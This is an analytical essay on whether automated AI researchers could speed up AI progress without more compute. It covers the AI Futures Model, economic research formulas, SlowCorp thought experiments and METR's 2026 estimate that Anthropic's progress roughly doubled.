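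In this model, labour therefore replaces compute mainly through better judgment. The builders assume that the best researcher in a thousand, about 3 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. If the pattern continued, an AI 9 standard deviations above the median would have 50 times the median researcher's taste. The model includes an upper limit, but nobody has tested whether taste keeps increasing this way beyond the human range. If noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, as one of Forethought's interviewees believed, the pattern would stop much sooner.

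With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, better taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. He expects a somewhat faster transition than the model predicts, and raised the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. His two main reasons were that the model ignores that companies with abundant labour might move to kinds of research that need less compute, and that AI might also speed up the design and production of hardware.

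### If compute stopped growing

In a 2026 discussion of how much AI progress would slow if hardware stopped growing, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on hardware growth. He thought AI would advance at about a quarter of its current speed without that growth, because it would lose both the hardware's direct contribution and half of the algorithmic progress.

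One of the AI Futures Model's builders checked this guess with the model. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the forecast for fully automated coding moved from 2030 to 2039, making the wait from the start of the halt about four times as long. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, the forecast was March 2031, and the wait was less than twice as long as it would have been without a halt. Companies would keep the chips they already had, so the effect of a halt would build up slowly.

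The builder then explained the result with simpler arithmetic. Experiment compute grows about threefold a year now, slowing to twofold by 2030 in the model. Labour grows twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold. Drawing on surveys and interviews, the builder assumed that ten times as much compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. For labour, the builder personally estimated that 100 times as much coding labour would about double research effort, then rounded this up to threefold to allow for other research work. On these figures, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

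Compute contributed 70% partly because it grew faster than labour, so the figure does not mean that compute would be 70% of the obstacle for automated researchers. If 100 times as many people triple research effort, the same pattern implies that 900 times as many would raise it about fivefold. This assumes the extra people have ordinary speed and ability, so automated researchers who thought faster or had better research taste would achieve more.

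Growing compute also makes scale-dependent advances more valuable after researchers have found them, an effect these formulas leave out. By Forethought's figures, it accounts for roughly half of the measured rate of algorithmic progress. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. So even Habryka's guess of one half may be too low for the past, if it has to cover both the experiments that compute made possible and the value it added to earlier discoveries.

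### Time and better evidence

Neither formula includes the time research takes. With Cobb–Douglas, unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, before any experiment could finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can happen at once, which better technology can raise. If the limit rises as fast as research inputs, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation could make growth faster without making it explosive.

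Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the role of compute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. This would avoid relying on companies' spending or people's guesses, but the budgets would have to differ very widely. With equal weights on labour and compute, cutting compute to a tenth leaves 32% of the original rate of progress under Cobb–Douglas, 28% with ρ at −0.2 and 24% with ρ at −0.4. Differences between researchers could easily hide such small gaps. Cutting compute to a thousandth leaves 3.2%, 1.0% and 0.5%. These are easier to tell apart in principle, but the researchers might make too few discoveries to measure the difference.

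## Whether the historical pattern holds once research is automated

The history of AI may be a poor guide to what automated researchers would achieve, though optimists and sceptics both rely on it. Labour and compute grew together throughout that history, whereas automation would quickly multiply labour and leave compute almost unchanged. On this third view, the past is compatible with both small and large speedups, and we can learn more by measuring research as AI takes over parts of it.

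### An experiment nobody has run

Ege Erdil told Patel that it is hard to get direct evidence about how far labour can go without extra compute, because no company or industry has run the experiment. The closest equivalent to having 30 times the labour for each chip would be cutting a whole industry's compute to a thirtieth.

Tamay Besiroglu added that some AI companies have several teams working on the initial training of models, with different numbers of people and chips. None has published the results. He would like to see them but doubts that they would settle much. The useful evidence would come from teams with far too many people for their chips, and companies rarely set up such teams because they are wasteful.

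Since 2012, the balance has moved in the opposite direction. Ryan Greenblatt's growth figures imply that each researcher now has 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as in 2012. If that ratio rose steadily, multiplying labour by 900 would return it to roughly its 2016 level. That might be encouraging, since people invented the transformer a year later, but the same compute per person allowed many more near-frontier experiments in 2016 because the largest models took far less computation than today's.

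Patel wondered whether other industries had faced something similar, such as a country that ran out of aluminium in wartime but had to build more bombers. Erdil thought this was a poor comparison because a manufacturer can use a worse metal and accept that the plane will burn more fuel, while he expected replacing capital with labour to be much harder.

The formulas economists use for research don't show whether the historical pattern would hold once research is automated either, because they were designed for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not several hundredfold.

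### Methods that suit the old ratio

The slow-company argument compares an ordinary AI company with SlowCorp, whose 800 employees have one week to use a year's worth of computation. One reader objected that SlowCorp would fail partly for reasons that have little to do with the value of labour. It would have 625,000 chip-years for each year of labour, but its methods would be designed for a few thousand. It also couldn't finish an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than a week. Real companies also have far more compute than they did in 2012, but it arrived gradually, and researchers adapted as it grew.

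The reader then imagined a world in which AI companies had always had few people and enormous numbers of chips. These companies would have learned to spread a training run over many more chips and finish it in a day. Software would choose many of the settings that people now adjust by hand. Models that think for longer before answering might have arrived one or two years earlier. The reader expected progress in that world to be much faster than SlowCorp's but slower than ours, and found it very hard to guess how much slower.

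The objection matters because the argument assumes that AutomatedCorp would outpace an ordinary company by the same factor as the ordinary company outpaces SlowCorp. Suppose the ordinary company makes 10 times as much progress as SlowCorp, but unsuitable methods account for a factor of 2.5. The shortage of labour then accounts for only a factor of 4, so AutomatedCorp would be 4 times as fast as the ordinary company, not 10 times.

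Greenblatt and Lifland's reply addresses part of this objection. They ask readers to ignore any limit on how quickly a training run can finish, for example by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast as ordinary ones, so that a year-long run takes a week. This addresses the unfinished training runs but not the unsuitable methods. However, the reader who raised the objection thought AutomatedCorp would have little trouble with its own methods, because its researchers would have so much time to invent better ones. So the objection weakens one argument for a large speedup without showing that the speedup would be small.

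Another reader changed only the timetable, giving every company 200,000 chips for 50 years and having SlowCorp's employees meet for one four-hour session each year. They do about as much work as before, with the same total compute, but can leave long experiments running between sessions. The reader expected this SlowCorp to achieve much more than the original, so intuitions about imaginary companies evidently depend on details unrelated to automation.

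Greenblatt has suggested that AutomatedCorp might adapt by aiming for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest it could do, and doing its research near that scale. It could then run a thousand times as many near-frontier experiments. He estimated that using smaller runs would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would recover in about two and a half months if it progressed 20 times as fast. The plan fails if the most valuable abilities appear only in larger models. But no company has yet had enough research labour to make this trade worthwhile, so the fact that none has tried it is weak evidence against it.

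### Pools of advances that open with compute

A 2026 note by Forethought describes another reason the past may mislead. If researchers draw all their discoveries from one pool and each advance is equally useful at every scale, the historical rate of discovery depends on how hard people searched and would be a reasonable starting point for a forecast with fixed compute.

But the largest known advances depend on scale. Forethought therefore considers a different model, in which each new level of compute makes a new pool of advances available. People explore a pool more thoroughly as more of them can run experiments at that level. The historical rate of progress would then depend partly on how often new pools became available.

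The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. Researchers have therefore seldom had long to explore one level of compute before the next became available, and only a few companies could afford the newest level. We know how fast people found advances under those conditions, but not how many they left undiscovered.

If compute stopped growing, automated researchers would have only the remaining algorithms that past growth had made discoverable, and progress could be slower than past rates suggest. But the most recent growth in compute might also have made more algorithms discoverable than any earlier growth did. In Forethought's example, a software intelligence explosion begins after training runs reach 10³² operations, and the automated researchers might find many algorithms that nobody could have found at 10²⁷.

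There is some evidence that pools differ in size. Andrej Karpathy added later methods to a digit reader from 1989, and further additions soon stopped helping, whereas the transformer alone probably made much larger training runs about 60 times as efficient. Someone who had measured only the first pool would have badly underestimated the second.

Forethought expects richer pools of undiscovered algorithms at larger scales, based on two analogies. A human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. There is also probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. Neither analogy shows how many algorithms remain to be found, and the note treats the pools as part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion.

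If this is right, the effect of automation also depends on when it arrives. If compute is growing quickly at the time, few of the advances that the newest compute makes possible will have been found. If compute has been flat for several years, human researchers will already have found the easier ones. We can't learn much about either case from the lag of an advance from 2017.

### Saved hours and extra code

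The only direct evidence comes from research and programming that AI has partly automated. In the same 2025 interview, Patel described a highly paid AI researcher who thought AI saved them four to eight hours a week in areas they knew well and 24 to 36 in less familiar ones. Erdil was sceptical of such claims because he couldn't see a matching acceleration in the data. Both could have been right, since a researcher who saves many hours doesn't necessarily make discoveries sooner.

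Counts of code, such as the eightfold rise at Anthropic, have a similar weakness, because writing code is only part of the work. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

Suppose a group of developers starts writing three times as much code and finishes 1.5 times as many projects. One possible explanation is that coding was half the work on each project and the other half didn't speed up. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the number of projects. Another is that the number of projects grows as a power of the amount of code, with an exponent of about 0.37. In that case, 900 times as much code would lead to about 12 times as many projects. A single observation of partial automation can therefore be consistent with either a low limit on output or a large further gain.

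An automated researcher could choose projects, review code and test it, as well as write it. Full automation might therefore bring a large speedup, even if the amount of finished work grew much more slowly than the amount of code while people still did the choosing, reviewing and testing.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most detailed study of AI research itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the main figures, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

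The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates a speedup of about 2 on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

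Faster progress could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7.

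The team also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against sceptics who expected an early shortage of compute. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR about what causes it and what might stop it.

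The result surprised some people who take the possibility of fast progress seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who expects full automation to bring a very large speedup, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Including the models that Anthropic used internally but hadn't released makes the rise look more continuous.

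### What the companies say

Anthropic has been more cautious in public, reporting in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

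Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the model as far below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Both statements could be true even if the speedup is large, because a model can be much worse than people overall and still do a great deal of their work, and the current trend may itself be steep.

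Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic had told investors it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, and requires that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. But Anthropic decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate.

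METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that it did substantially better than the previous model on tasks whose results a computer can check. One of the main tests was to speed up the training of a small GPT-2 model on a limited budget. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. The evidence so far therefore comes from AI systems that help human researchers, not from systems that fully automate research.

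OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to outside users that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). This classifies the model's abilities but doesn't measure how much faster research goes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks more useful measures, including how much researchers use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how fast the company's models improve. It concludes that the agents' performance remains uneven.

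### How much extra labour a doubling implies

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the increase in labour needed.

Overall progress comes from better software and from growth in training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. For overall progress to double while compute grows no faster than before, software has to contribute one and a half years of progress per year instead of half a year, so it must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

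Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If it grows with the square root of labour, as in a simple Cobb–Douglas formula, speeding it up 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on roughly 10 times the labour. Anthropic's employees informally report a figure of about 12.

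Cotra uses "ten times the labour" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

The table shows the results of applying the first two steps to METR's other results. The calculations assume that AI caused the entire acceleration and that software previously contributed half of all progress.

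| Analysis | Overall speedup | Software speedup | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

The employees' figure of 12 fits the main estimate fairly well once the easier discoveries begin to run out, but it would be far too high if the all-developer figure of 1.4 were right.

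There are good reasons to distrust employees' estimates. Among heavy users of an earlier Anthropic model, the median reported gain was twofold and the mean over threefold. *wunan's shortform* quotes a doubter who suspected the numbers were inflated, and a reply that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed and the framing of the questions, and noted that it had struggled to get accurate answers to similar surveys in its own research.

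Exaggeration by employees wouldn't necessarily weaken the case for a large speedup. Suppose software is improving 2.8 times as fast because of AI. If that took 12 times the labour, progress grows with labour to the power of about 0.4. If it took only 4 times the labour, the exponent is about 0.7, and extra labour speeds up progress more than the employees' own figure implies. Their exaggeration would weaken the case only if progress had sped up less than METR estimates.

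These numbers still don't determine what 900 times the labour would do. If the software speedup keeps growing as labour to the power of 0.4, it would be about 17-fold. A formula with a ceiling of about 11-fold can fit the same observation, a 2.8-fold speedup from 12 times the labour, but it gives only a 7-fold speedup. The observation counts against the strictest sceptics, who think no amount of labour could more than double the rate of progress. It is consistent with Erdil's milder view that software will improve considerably before a lack of compute stops it.

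### Whether the acceleration can last

One year of faster progress could also be the start of a one-time gain. In the independent-lag model, if researchers search 2.8 times as fast and the original lag is five years, software progress runs 2.8 times as fast for a little under two years. By then the researchers have worked through most of the backlog, and progress returns to its old rate. In the chained-lag model, the faster rate would continue. Both models predict the same rate of progress for the first year, so METR's measurement can't distinguish between them.

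In the article's subtitle, Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that better AI will keep speeding up research faster than the remaining discoveries become harder. Another year of data would help test that assumption, especially if progress slowed while the models kept getting better at research.

Such a slowdown may be hard to recognise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's compute kept growing while METR collected its data, so the results show only that extra labour can speed up progress at a company whose supply of chips is increasing. A software intelligence explosion would require progress to speed up without that increase, which is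 harder.

### Research that needs few experiments

Mathematicians can check a proof without training a model, so a shortage of compute for experiments matters much less to them than to AI researchers. In 张's example, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, largely by combining ideas already in the literature. This suggests that some results can be found just by combining known ideas, but a single case can't show how many such results there are or how quickly a large workforce would find them.

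Some AI research is similar. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no computation to discover, and a researcher can often check such a method with mathematics or a short test. Automated researchers might therefore find more of these methods quickly, even with a fixed supply of chips.

Most other ideas in AI, including the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, can only be tested with training runs. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how quickly automated researchers would find such ideas.
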